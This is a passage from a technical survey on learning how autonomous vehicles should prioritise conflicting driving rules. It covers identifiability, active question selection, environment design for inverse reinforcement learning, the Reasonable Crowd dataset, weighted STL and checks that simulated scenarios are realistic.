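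Once the scenario forces a conflict when Ruth has definitely fallen, the designer can lower the chance that she fell. These versions are no longer strictly forced conflicts, since Ruth may only have dropped a shampoo bottle, and staying out would then obey both norms. But they are the ones that measure how much care outweighs privacy. If the penalty for going in is the privacy weight, and the penalty for staying out is the care weight multiplied by the chance of a fall, an agent that goes in at 3% and stays out at 1% weights care between 33 and 100 times as heavily as privacy. This range is valid only if the agent uses the stated chance, and a loud thud followed by silence may lead it to estimate a much higher one.

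## Choosing scenarios that reveal the priority order

Dilemmas take work to build and time to answer, so designers need scenarios whose answers narrow down the priorities quickly. How far the answers can narrow them depends on identifiability. A set of weights or a priority order is identifiable if the answers to all the available scenarios would rule out every other candidate.

### What one comparison reveals

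Take the scores from the first table about the fallen rider. If someone prefers edging over (left) to braking in lane (right), their weights must satisfy

0.5 × line + 3 × braking ≤ 0.2 × clearance + 4 × braking

In general, preferring trajectory a to trajectory b gives one linear inequality:

w₁(v₁(b) − v₁(a)) + w₂(v₂(b) − v₂(a)) + … ≥ 0

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) describes each answer to a comparison as a cut through the space of possible weights that keeps only the weights on one side. Further answers shrink the remaining region, but never to a single point, because doubling every weight doubles both sides of every inequality. Comparisons can therefore only determine the ratios between weights.

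*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this kind of ambiguity representational and considers it harmless because the candidates lead to the same behaviour in every environment. The kind worth removing is experimental ambiguity, which arises when two candidates both fit everything observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

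More comparisons don't necessarily reveal the weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that a learner given random pairs can often predict new answers well without being able to recover the weights, even if the answers contain no mistakes. A learner that chooses its own questions can recover them. For a car, good predictions on typical pairs may not extend to a rare conflict.

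A priority order has no scale to estimate, but learning it requires more tightly controlled comparisons. Swapping two neighbouring rules changes which trajectory is preferred only if the two trajectories tie on every higher rule and each does better than the other on one of the two neighbours. Comparing every neighbouring pair in this way takes 13 answers for 14 rules and settles the whole order, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

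Some rules that never conflict by themselves can still be compared in isolation. In the earlier example of the lorry on an open road, pulling out and speeding up both avoid the collision, so the choice between them depends only on whether the lane rule or the speed limit takes priority.

The lane and correct-side rules overlap, so isolating them requires scoring violations by degree. For example, one trajectory could drift 2 metres into a neighbouring lane of traffic going the same way, while the other strays 0.3 metres over the centre line.

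### How many questions an order needs

With 14 rules, 13 answers can confirm an order that someone has already guessed, but finding the order takes more. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) explains that a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so no method can always succeed with fewer questions than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings. Fourteen rules have about 87 billion possible orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 36.3, so a method that always succeeds needs at least 37 error-free answers. Asking about every pair would take 91 questions.

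A simple method comes close to the minimum number of answers. The designer places the rules one at a time, comparing each new rule with the middle one of those already placed, then with the middle one of the half where it belongs, and so on until its position is clear. This never needs more than 41 answers for 14 rules.

Annotators make errors. Suppose they are independent and each is right 84% of the time, the median agreement with the consensus in Helou and colleagues' data. A majority vote of five would then be right about 97% of the time, but the chance of getting 37 questions all right would be only 30%. Fifteen votes per question would raise that chance to about 97%, but would require 555 votes instead of 185.

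Errors can also produce circular answers, which no order fits. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2010) therefore presents an algorithm that looks for the order that disagrees with the fewest answers. The algorithm uses earlier answers to choose each new comparison, so it needs almost as few comparisons as possible. The standard guarantee for pairs chosen in advance is much weaker.

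### Scenarios that break several rules at once

These counts assume that each answer compares two rules. If a trajectory breaks several rules, the answer doesn't show which of them decided it.

Suppose the ego car is travelling at 20 m/s when the rider falls. The three rules are the same as before (1.5 metres of clearance, no crossing the solid line, no braking above 3 m/s²), but the car now simply passes or fails each one. It can brake at up to 8 m/s².

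| Scene | Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory | Orders left (of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider 25.5 m ahead, oncoming lane empty | Swerve (breaks line) | Stop half a metre short (breaks clearance and braking) | 4 |
| Rider 50 m ahead, oncoming car leaves little room | Brake hard and stop (breaks braking) | Squeeze past (breaks clearance and line) | 2 |
| Rider at the edge of the lane | Brake hard and edge over (breaks braking and line) | Hold course (breaks clearance) | 2 |

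In the first scene, the viewer may have rejected stopping because the car came too close to the rider or because it braked too hard, so the answer shows only that the line rule isn't at the top. The second answer shows that the braking rule isn't at the top either, so clearance must be. Two orders remain, because either the line rule or the braking rule could come second.

The third answer fits both, and any number of similar answers would too, because clearance decides every comparison in which only one trajectory keeps its distance.

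To separate the two orders, both trajectories must keep their clearance, with one breaking only the line rule and the other only the braking rule. The designer can arrange this by putting the rider 50 metres ahead and leaving the oncoming lane empty. The car can then brake at 4.1 m/s² and stop 1.5 metres short, or swerve and pass with 1.5 metres to spare. A viewer who prefers the stop ranks the line rule above the braking rule, and one who prefers the swerve ranks them in reverse. Any distance to the rider between about 27 and 68 metres would work.

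Mixed comparisons, which set one rule against two, are a reasonable way to begin. With all six orders still possible, a mixed question splits them four and two and gives 0.92 bits, while a question about two isolated rules splits them three and three and gives 1 bit. Mixed questions stop giving information about the order only once the top rule is known, and they are needed again later to test whether lower rules can together outweigh a higher one.

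The problem is much worse with 14 rules. In Helou and colleagues' data, each trajectory breaks about four rules. If all rules were equally likely to be broken, and independently of each other, only about one random pair of trajectories in 6,500 would isolate the two lowest rules, so the 1,682 pairs in the data would probably include none. Some rules also tend to be broken together, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians and keeping clearance from them, and more data of the same kind would not show which one takes priority.

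Errors in the lower half of a priority order are easy to overlook because the order can still fit the data well. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) studies learning priority orders from observed choices, without asking questions. The sample needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, and a computer can find the best-fitting order in polynomial time. These results are encouraging for prediction, but if the two lowest rules decide one comparison in thousands, swapping them hardly changes the fit.

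### Letting an algorithm choose the question

To learn weights, an algorithm can keep a large sample of candidates that fit the person's answers so far and look for the pair of trajectories that would best tell those candidates apart. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) does this by volume removal, which means choosing the pair that will eliminate as much of the space of weights as possible, whichever way the person answers. In a driving simulation, the algorithm converged on the desired weights faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

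Because people make mistakes, the algorithm reduces a candidate's probability instead of deleting it. A common assumption is that someone with weights w prefers a to b with probability

P(a | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost(a) − cost(b)))

where cost is the weighted total of violations. Volume removal then picks the pair that maximises the smaller of two averages over the candidates, 1 − P(a | w) and 1 − P(b | w).

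Bıyık points out that a question that can't teach anything can count as optimal. If the two trajectories are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so both averages are 0.5, the highest possible score.

Information gain fixes this by subtracting the person's uncertainty from the algorithm's:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. The table compares three questions when half the candidates favour a and half favour b.

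| Question | Chance of choosing a (first half of candidates) | Chance of choosing a (second half) | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nearly equal trajectories | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Clearly different trajectories | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between them, although the last question is worth about 25 times as much as the second.

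Experiments support this analysis. Bıyık found that learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four simulated tasks, each repeated 100 times. In user studies with 15 people in simulation and 12 with a real robot arm, participants answered 15 questions from each method. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in simulation they preferred the resulting behaviour. Offering an "about equal" answer also reduced the number of wrong answers from simulated users.

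Existing recordings are still worth using if the system learns from them before choosing questions. Bıyık proves that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. In the driving task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone. The demonstrations have to be good, though. In a robot-arm task where good ones were hard to produce, learning was slower when it started with three demonstrations than with one.

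According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), information gain favours pairs of trajectories that score equally under the current best estimate but differ as much as possible in their features. With 14 rules, such a pair could easily differ on ten. That may be efficient for fitting weights if the model is right, but the answer wouldn't show which rule takes priority, and a viewer would probably attend to only two or three of the differences.

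*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses part of this by focusing questions on features that earlier data left unclear, and by modelling which features the person will attend to. Bıyık instead subtracts a penalty that is smaller when one feature differs much more than the others. That penalty would need changing for rule conflicts, because if only one rule differs, the better trajectory is obvious and the answer gives no information about priorities. A suitable penalty would apply to the third-largest difference but not to the two largest.

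### Keeping to scenarios that can exist

The most informative comparison may involve a scenario that cannot happen. With the weights from the first table, crossing the line by 1 metre carries a penalty of 4 points, the same as exceeding the braking limit by 8 m/s². A comparison near that balance would best test the ratio of the two weights, but it would require braking at 11 m/s², which is harder than the car can brake.

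Only the ratio matters, so the designer can halve both violations and compare half a metre over the line with braking at 7 m/s². But if the line weight were ten times larger, the same braking would be balanced by 5 centimetres over the line, a distance nobody watching a video would notice. The answers could then show only that the ratio is above some value.

Sadigh and colleagues restrict their search to trajectories that obey the laws of motion. A dilemma must also have a plausible layout and a forced conflict, and the simulator must be able to run it. It is hard to express all these conditions inside an optimisation, so it is safer to generate a large pool of scenarios, discard those that fail the tests, and select from the rest.

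Selecting questions from a pool seems to work almost as well as creating new ones. Bıyık used a pool of 500,000 random pairs to compare volume removal and information gain. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a controller trained on 20 comparisons selected from a pool came close to one trained on 280. However, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) reports that creating new questions worked best for tuning a wheeled robot's controller, although selecting from a pool sometimes matched it. That advantage may not carry over to dilemmas, because they must be checked for realism and forced conflict, and controller settings don't need those checks.

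The pool also needs sensible trajectories within each scenario. *CRED* (2026) samples candidate weights, keeps a varied subset, computes the best trajectory under each, and asks about the most informative pair. Each option is therefore what a person with some plausible set of priorities would do. *CRED* also varies the environment, because a single environment may not bring out all the features.

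The same procedure works for priority orders. A program can sample orders that fit the answers so far and compute which trajectory each order ranks highest in every scenario in the pool. It then picks the scenario that splits the orders most evenly. In the example with the fallen rider, the two remaining orders lead to the same trajectory in all three original scenes but to different ones in the fourth.

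### Choosing environments instead of pairs

People can also drive through the scenario themselves, and the designer then chooses only the environment. Inferring what someone wants from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Drivers have more options than people comparing two videos, but the environment determines what can be learned from their choices.

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can build any environment. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices between states. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, repeatedly halving the range of possible odds until the agent is indifferent. Each environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.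 The vacuum robot's broken glass, with its adjustable chance of injury, is a simple version of the same idea.

Real experimenters have a limited set of environments to choose from, so Amin and Singh propose picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most candidate reward functions even if the agent behaves in the least informative way. They tested this on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's value was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5. If the agent always takes the shortest path to the large reward, watching it for longer won't show whether it values the small ones.

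*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents a method that searches for the environment in which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. The method located all three goals in a maze after three rounds, while learning from a fixed maze or from random mazes did not. The results on harder control tasks were mixed. In unseen continuous mazes, the learned rewards reached 71% of expert performance, compared with 53% for randomly chosen environments. For two of the three simulated robots, random choice did as well or slightly better on unseen environments.

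*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which chooses the environment that would add the most information where earlier demonstrations provided little. With 100 mazes to choose from, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes for 100 demonstrations. But when the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, it chose them almost in rotation and did little better than cycling through them.

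The two groups disagree about unsolvable mazes. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that these mazes give no information, and count avoiding them as an advantage of their method. Villin and colleagues' method often selects them. Their simulated expert moves at random when it can't reach a goal, which reveals that the squares it can reach are all worth the same. That inference depends on knowing exactly how the expert behaves when its choices don't affect the outcome. A person facing an unavoidable crash may freeze, or brake out of habit, so a study of people should remove such scenarios before selection starts.

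Villin and colleagues also prove that the error on a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that no environment in the pool reveals, and only a better pool can reduce it. For the five driving rules, a pool without a single-lane tunnel or a crowded street would leave some of this second error, however well the algorithm chose from the pool.

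### When to stop, and which rules to leave unranked

Bıyık gives each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stops when no available question's value exceeds its penalty. This stopping rule is the best one for an algorithm that plans one question at a time. In simulations with four tasks, it stopped the questions near the point where the total benefit peaked.

The algorithm would stop when information gain is low, which can mean either that the order is settled or that no scenario in the pool can settle it. Researchers should therefore list the orders that still fit when it stops, and check whether any scenario they could build would distinguish them. If none would, they can leave several orders unresolved. In a related result, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the expected loss from uncertainty is zero in every available environment, acting on the average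 estimate is optimal in all of them.

Some pairs of rules should stay unranked because people have no settled preference between them. An algorithm that allows only "A above B" or "B above A" handles these pairs badly. Suppose 14 people split evenly, and the model assumes that each is right 84% of the time. Both rankings are then as likely as they were at the start, and another vote is still expected to provide 0.37 bits of information. The algorithm may therefore keep asking about this pair instead of ones it could settle.

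Adding "unranked" as a third possibility, under which each answer is a coin toss, solves the problem. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, a 7–7 split raises the probability of "unranked" to 97%, while an 11–3 split raises the probability of the majority's ranking to 91%. Helou and colleagues got an 11–3 split on a scene that traded clearance on the left against clearance on the right, two rules that their rulebook leaves unranked. One scene isn't enough to overturn the rulebook, since the violations may have differed in size, but the result is a reason to test the pair in more scenes, with the sizes matched and the sides swapped.

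Allowing unranked pairs also makes the study longer. Even if nobody ranks A against B or B against C, people may still rank A against C. In the worst case, where no pair is ranked, researchers would have to ask about all 91 pairs of 14 rules instead of about 40. They can save some effort by starting with the pairs whose order decides the most scenarios in the pool.

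## Collecting judgements and fitting priorities

After choosing scenarios, researchers need judges to assess the trajectories and a fitting method to turn the judgements into rule weights or a priority order. The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of method, because a viewer, a driver, a lawyer and a language model answer different questions.

### What each kind of label measures

| Source of labels | What it measures | Main weakness |
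|---|---|---|
| People choosing between videos | Which finished trajectory looks more reasonable | Viewers judge speed and comfort poorly |
| People driving in a simulator | What a driver does in the time available | Skill, habit and reaction time affect the result |
| Experts or the law | What an authority wants the car to do | Other people may disagree |
| Model judges | What a model predicts people would accept | The prediction needs checking against people |

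Videos of complete trajectories show the viewer how each one ends, so nobody has to guess how hard the car can brake. The viewer also can't pick a third option, so the answer can show which rule takes priority even if the scenario allowed the car to obey both. The forced-conflict test matters more when people drive, because a driver could take that third option.

Viewers' judgements still depend on what they believe the car can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a pair of videos. In the first, a car stays behind a slow vehicle, and in the second, it legally overtakes. Someone who doubts that the car can return safely to its lane may prefer the first video, even if they care no more about safety than someone who trusts the car.

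Raters can also score trajectories instead of choosing between them. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, raters scored three trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. Scores show how much better one trajectory is than another, although raters may use the scale differently. The top-ranked trajectory always scored at least 6, the minimum for safe and feasible driving, so few of these scenes are likely to be severe dilemmas.

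Recorded driving can supply comparisons without asking anyone. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) describes a virtual judge that picks whichever of the simulated driving styles is closer to recorded human driving. The learning algorithm starts with these choices, then learns from a real person's. The virtual judge is a poor substitute for that person, because drivers tend to want a self-driving car to drive differently from the way they do, according to research cited in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023).

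Experts may agree with one another more than members of the public do. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), three project researchers labelled the safety of planned trajectories more consistently than two other annotators, who struggled to work out the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. But colleagues on one project may share assumptions, so their consistency doesn't show that they were right.

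The evidence on general-purpose models as judges is discouraging. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 33,577 two-second clips of human driving that had scored badly on standard driving rules. Annotators still considered about 85% of them reasonable. On a test set where 76.7% of clips were reasonable, GPT-5.4 was right 76.7% of the time, the same as approving every clip. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, it would score the reasonable one higher 49% of the time, compared with 79% for the paper's smaller model, which was trained on human labels. The smaller model selects which rules apply, and ordinary code does the measurements. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

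These labels show whether driving was acceptable, not which rule takes priority. If annotators accept a clip that breaks a rule, the training procedure treats that rule as irrelevant in the clip, even though it may have applied but been overridden by a more important one.

### The Reasonable Crowd dataset

Helou and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, built the main dataset for trade-offs between driving rules. It contains 576 trajectories through 92 scenarios, and 65 annotators made 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs of trajectories. The team built some scenarios by hand and picked others from many that a traffic simulator had produced. All the scenarios take place in sunshine on two small maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

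Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched two videos of the ego vehicle driving through the same scenario and chose the more reasonable driving. They needed over 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had to pass a test of easy pairs. Each pair received about 24 judgements on average. More than 90% of annotators agreed on 763 pairs, while the majority was 60% or less on 180 pairs.

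Helou and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into labels. It has the same form as the earlier formula for people who make mistakes, but each trajectory gets its own score instead of a weighted total of violations, and a higher score is better. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely, and the trajectory with the higher score in each pair is labelled "more reasonable". This label can differ from the majority vote. Suppose 14 people judge each of three pairs. A beats B by 8 to 6, B beats C by 13 to 1, and A and C tie. B has 19 votes in total, A has 15 and C has 8, so B scores highest and is labelled more reasonable than A. The labels can never be circular, which makes them easier to fit, but they don't show how close the vote was.

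Each fitted model predicted the label from the differences between two trajectories' violation scores on 14 rules. The tests used scenarios that were not in the training data.

| Model | All pairs | Majority of 60% or less | Majority above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (one weight per rule) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
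| Expert rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |

The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time. The experts wrote their rulebook without seeing the data, so its result is impressive. Logistic regression uses a weighted total of violations, so the second and third rows directly compare weights with a priority order. The gap of 0.7 points is much smaller than the variation between test runs, so the dataset doesn't show which is better. The random forest gains about three points by letting the effect of one rule depend on the others. However, in one pair, both it and logistic regression rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

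Human disagreement explains only part of the rulebook's errors. The rulebook got about 13% of the near-unanimous pairs wrong. These roughly 100 pairs make up a quarter of all its mistakes.

Some of the rulebook's mistakes came from how its rules measure violations. In one scenario it ranked a lane change higher because the ego stayed farther from a pedestrian beside the road, but none of the 14 annotators preferred the lane change, probably because the rule required too large a distance. In another, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the trajectory with the worse clearance score, apparently because the ego was driving much more slowly. Swapping priorities to fix such cases would damage an order that may be correct.

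The dataset's videos also don't always show whether a collision happened. Other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the ego, so real drivers in their place might have braked and prevented some of the collisions. Helou and colleagues recommend asking annotators to comment on each choice, to help show which of a trajectory's four or so broken rules decided the answer.

### Slight violations of important rules

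The best evidence against a strict rule order is the earlier pair in which all 14 annotators accepted a slight breach of the higher-ranked correct-side rule to avoid a large clearance violation. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that are smaller than a threshold learned from data.

One pair isn't enough to show that thresholds are the right repair, because the experts may have put the two rules in the wrong order, or people may be using weights. Varying the sizes of the violations would separate these explanations. If the order were wrong, people would accept crossing the centre line by any distance to avoid a clearance violation. If people used a threshold, they would accept crossing only up to a fixed distance, however bad the clearance violation was. If they used weights, the distance they accepted would grow as the clearance violation got worse.

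Thresholds also need care because they can create circular preferences. This can happen, for example, when the line rule comes first, clearance comes second, and the model ignores differences of less than 0.3 metres in distance over the line.

| Trajectory | Over the line (m) | Clearance missing (m) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y, because the line differences are too small to count. But X beats Z, because 0.4 metres does count, so the preferences form a cycle. Ignoring the first 0.3 metres of each trajectory's own violation removes the cycle and ranks Y first, X second and Z third.

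### Re-ranking the rules for each scenario

Chang and colleagues used the same labels to test their grouped rulebook, leaving out progress and comfort because of the dataset's limitations. Their default order of the remaining five groups agreed with 80.9% of the labels. They had designed it independently of the dataset, so this is a fair test. They also wrote an algorithm that adapts the order to people's answers:

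1. Measure how often the current order agrees with the labels.
2. Try swapping each pair of groups.
3. Keep the swap that raises agreement most.
4. Repeat until no swap helps.

They ran it separately on each scenario, with the safety-critical rules fixed at the top. Agreement rose to 85.08% when only neighbouring groups could swap and to 85.97% when any two could. Both versions finished within two rounds, and trying every order gave the same 85.97%. Four groups have only 24 possible orders, so swapping saves little computation here, although it would matter with more groups.

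Chang and colleagues chose the scenario-specific orders for their agreement with the labels, and they report no separate test set for the higher figures. They did use held-out scenarios when tuning the rules' numerical limits, such as the required clearance, but this raised agreement only to 81.8%. A rise of five points on 1,682 pairs is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. Choosing the best of 24 orders for a scenario with about 18 pairs could easily gain one pair by luck.

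A better test would be to choose the order from features of the scene, such as pedestrians walking towards the car, and measure agreement on new scenarios. A car on the road would need such a method anyway, because no annotators will have labelled the situation it faces.

### Fitting weights inside a formula

The weighted STL formulas described earlier can also rank trajectories under several rules. If the formula joins the rules with "and", a trajectory's score is the smallest of the rules' weighted robustness values. Fitting means finding weights that give preferred trajectories higher scores than rejected ones.

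In the 2023 study, Karagulle and colleagues showed eight people 50 pairs of simulated trajectories at a stop sign, and eight people 50 pairs at a pedestrian crossing. The program tried 1,000 random sets of weights for each person and kept a set that ordered the training pairs well. The chosen weights were right on 77.0% of unseen pairs at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A Bradley-Terry model using general features of the motion scored 75.7% and 88.4%.

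The main advantage is a safety guarantee that a rule-breaking trajectory never outranks a rule-abiding one, because positive weights can't change the sign of the robustness. In a test with one participant's data, the Bradley-Terry model chose the rule-abiding trajectory only 40% of the time when trained on rule-abiding driving alone. Adding violations to the training data raised this to 87%.

Every trajectory in the human study obeyed the traffic rules, however, so the weights describe how people like a car to comply. In a forced conflict every trajectory has a negative score, the guarantee no longer helps, and the worst weighted violation decides. Take the earlier rules A, B and C, with weights of 4, 3 and 2:

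| The agent must either | Weighted total | Strict order | Weighted STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break A, or break both B and C | Breaks A | Breaks B and C | Breaks B and C |
| Break A half as badly, or break B | Breaks A | Breaks B | Breaks A |

Weighted STL accounts for severity but doesn't add up violations of different rules, so it will fit people's judgements poorly if they do add them up.

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) show in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* that a given formula may also be unable to produce some rankings, whatever its weights. Their example has two requirements and four trajectories. The trajectories range from a large margin on the first requirement and a tiny one on the second to the reverse. Adjusting the weights produces only 7 of the 24 possible rankings, and none of the 7 puts the two most lopsided trajectories in the top two places.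 Writing the formula twice, joined by "or", leaves its meaning unchanged but makes all 24 rankings possible. A poor fit may therefore come from how the formula is written, even if the annotators were perfectly consistent.

A formula that fits its training data well can still predict new cases poorly. Karagulle and colleagues learn weights by exact optimisation, taking logarithms to turn products of weights into sums that a standard solver can handle. They used this method to predict finishing orders at Formula 1's Monza race from earlier years. With retired cars included, a formula without lap times ordered 90.2% of pairs correctly in the training races but only 64.7% in the 2025 race. Adding lap times brought both figures to 85.3%. Studies of people usually have far less data, since even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants in the driving study.

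### When the outcome is uncertain

All these methods assume that the violations are known, but a driver often has to choose before knowing what a pedestrian will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The risk might be the average violation, the worst case or a high percentile. The rule's score is then

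max(risk − threshold, 0)

and the rulebook compares these scores as usual. Because the threshold applies to each trajectory separately, the preferences can't be circular.

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

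| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Average collision score | Worst collision score | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. If the collision rule allows a 0.1% chance of collision, it is best to keep going. If it allows no risk, the car should brake to a stop, or move over if the lane rule's threshold allows a metre. If the collision rule uses the worst case with a threshold of, say, 200, slowing gently is best.

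The order of the rules is the same in all these cases. Wongpiromsarn sets the priorities and thresholds by hand. Learning them from people's choices would be harder, because someone who keeps going may care little about pedestrians or may accept a risk of one in a thousand. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by stating the probability and varying it, as with the vacuum robot and the broken glass.

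### Fitting three rules to ten judgements

The following invented judgements use the clearance, line and braking rules from the fallen rider example. Each entry lists all of the trajectory's violations. The last column shows what the answer implies if the person gives the three rules weights c, l and b.

| | Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m over the line | 0.5 m of clearance missing | c > 2l |
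| 2 | 3 m/s² of excess braking | 0.5 m of clearance missing | c > 6b |
| 3 | 2 m/s² of excess braking | 1 m over the line | l > 2b |
| 4 | 4 m/s² of excess braking | 1 m over the line | l > 4b |
| 5 | 0.5 m over the line | 4 m/s² of excess braking | l < 8b |
| 6 | 0.1 m of clearance missing | 1.5 m over the line | c < 15l |
| 7 | 1.5 m over the line | 0.5 m of clearance missing | c > 3l |
| 8 | 0.5 m over the line and 3 m/s² of excess braking | 0.5 m of clearance missing | c > l + 6b |
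| 9 | 5 m/s² of excess braking | 1 m of clearance missing | c > 5b |
| 10 | 1 m of clearance missing | 2 m/s² of excess braking | c < 2b |

With three rules, a researcher can simply try all six strict orders.

| Order, highest first | Judgements it fits |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, braking | 7 |
| Clearance, braking, line | 6 |
| Line, clearance, braking | 5 |
| Line, braking, clearance | 4 |
| Braking, clearance, line | 4 |
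| Braking, line, clearance | 3 |

The best order fails on judgements 5, 6 and 10. Its lead over the second-best order is fragile because the two differ only on judgements 3, 4 and 5.

Weights do better, since setting b to 1, c to 50 and l to 6 fits nine of the ten judgements. No weights can fit all ten, because judgement 10 contradicts judgements 2 and 9. Judgement 10 may be a mistake, but the researcher should watch the video before discarding it. If a lorry was close behind the ego, the person may have had a good reason to avoid hard braking, and the list of rules is missing one about the vehicle behind.

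The nine consistent answers put l between 4 and 8 times b, and c between 3 and 15 times l, so c could be from 12 to 120 times b. Single judgements set these limits. If judgement 5 were left out, l = 100 and c = 500 would fit the other eight consistent answers just as well but would predict judgement 5 wrongly. The score of nine out of ten therefore measures fit to the judgements already collected, and accuracy on new ones could be lower.

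A priority order with thresholds also fits nine judgements. It ranks clearance first, then the line, then braking, but ignores the first 0.2 metres of missing clearance and the first 0.5 metres over the line, so judgements 5 and 6 are no longer exceptions.

An eleventh question can distinguish between the two models by comparing a trajectory that goes 0.5 metres over the line with one that brakes 1.5 m/s² too hard. Every set of weights that fits the nine answers ranks the braking trajectory higher, because half of l is more than 2b. The order with thresholds ranks the line-crossing trajectory higher, because it does not penalise the half metre.

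## Checking that the scenarios are realistic

Priorities learned in a simulator are useful only if its scenarios resemble real situations. "Realistic" can mean four things here: that the motion is physically possible, that other road users behave as people would, that such conflicts occur in real life, and that judges respond as they would in the real situation.

A scenario can pass one of these tests and fail another. A cyclist who deliberately rides at a car moves in a physically possible way but doesn't behave like most cyclists. Any home could have broken glass on the floor during a phone call, but someone who reads about it may choose differently from someone who is standing there.

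### Motion that a vehicle could make

The simplest checks compare each road user's acceleration, turning rate and position with physical limits. Searches that optimize only for collisions often produce motion that exceeds these limits. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes attacking vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to intercept the ego vehicle.

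In training, their own method ranks any trajectory that obeys the map's constraints above any that doesn't, and uses aggression and realism only to rank the trajectories that obey them. This small priority order kept nearly 90% of trajectories within the constraints. Without the map constraint, the model learned to take short cuts off the road. A weighted penalty worked better than no constraint but worse than the strict order.

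Models trained on real traffic need the same checks. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that their final model generated overlapping vehicles at a rate of 8.88%. Recordings also contain errors. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and found that about 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The collisions were almost certainly labelling errors. If a designer copies such an error into a scenario, the no-collision rule may be impossible to satisfy from the start.

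### Road users who behave like people

The best-known measure of realistic behaviour comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 possible continuations, each 8 seconds long. A program then compares ten features of these continuations, including speed, distance to the nearest object and running red lights, with what really happened. If 30% of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow band as the recorded speed, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of 0.3. The final score is a weighted average over the features.

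*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists scores under the 2025 version of the measure: 0.40 for vehicles that keep their current velocity, 0.786 for the best learned model in the list, and 0.833 for the recordings. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a hand-written traffic simulator, scored 0.653 under the 2024 version.

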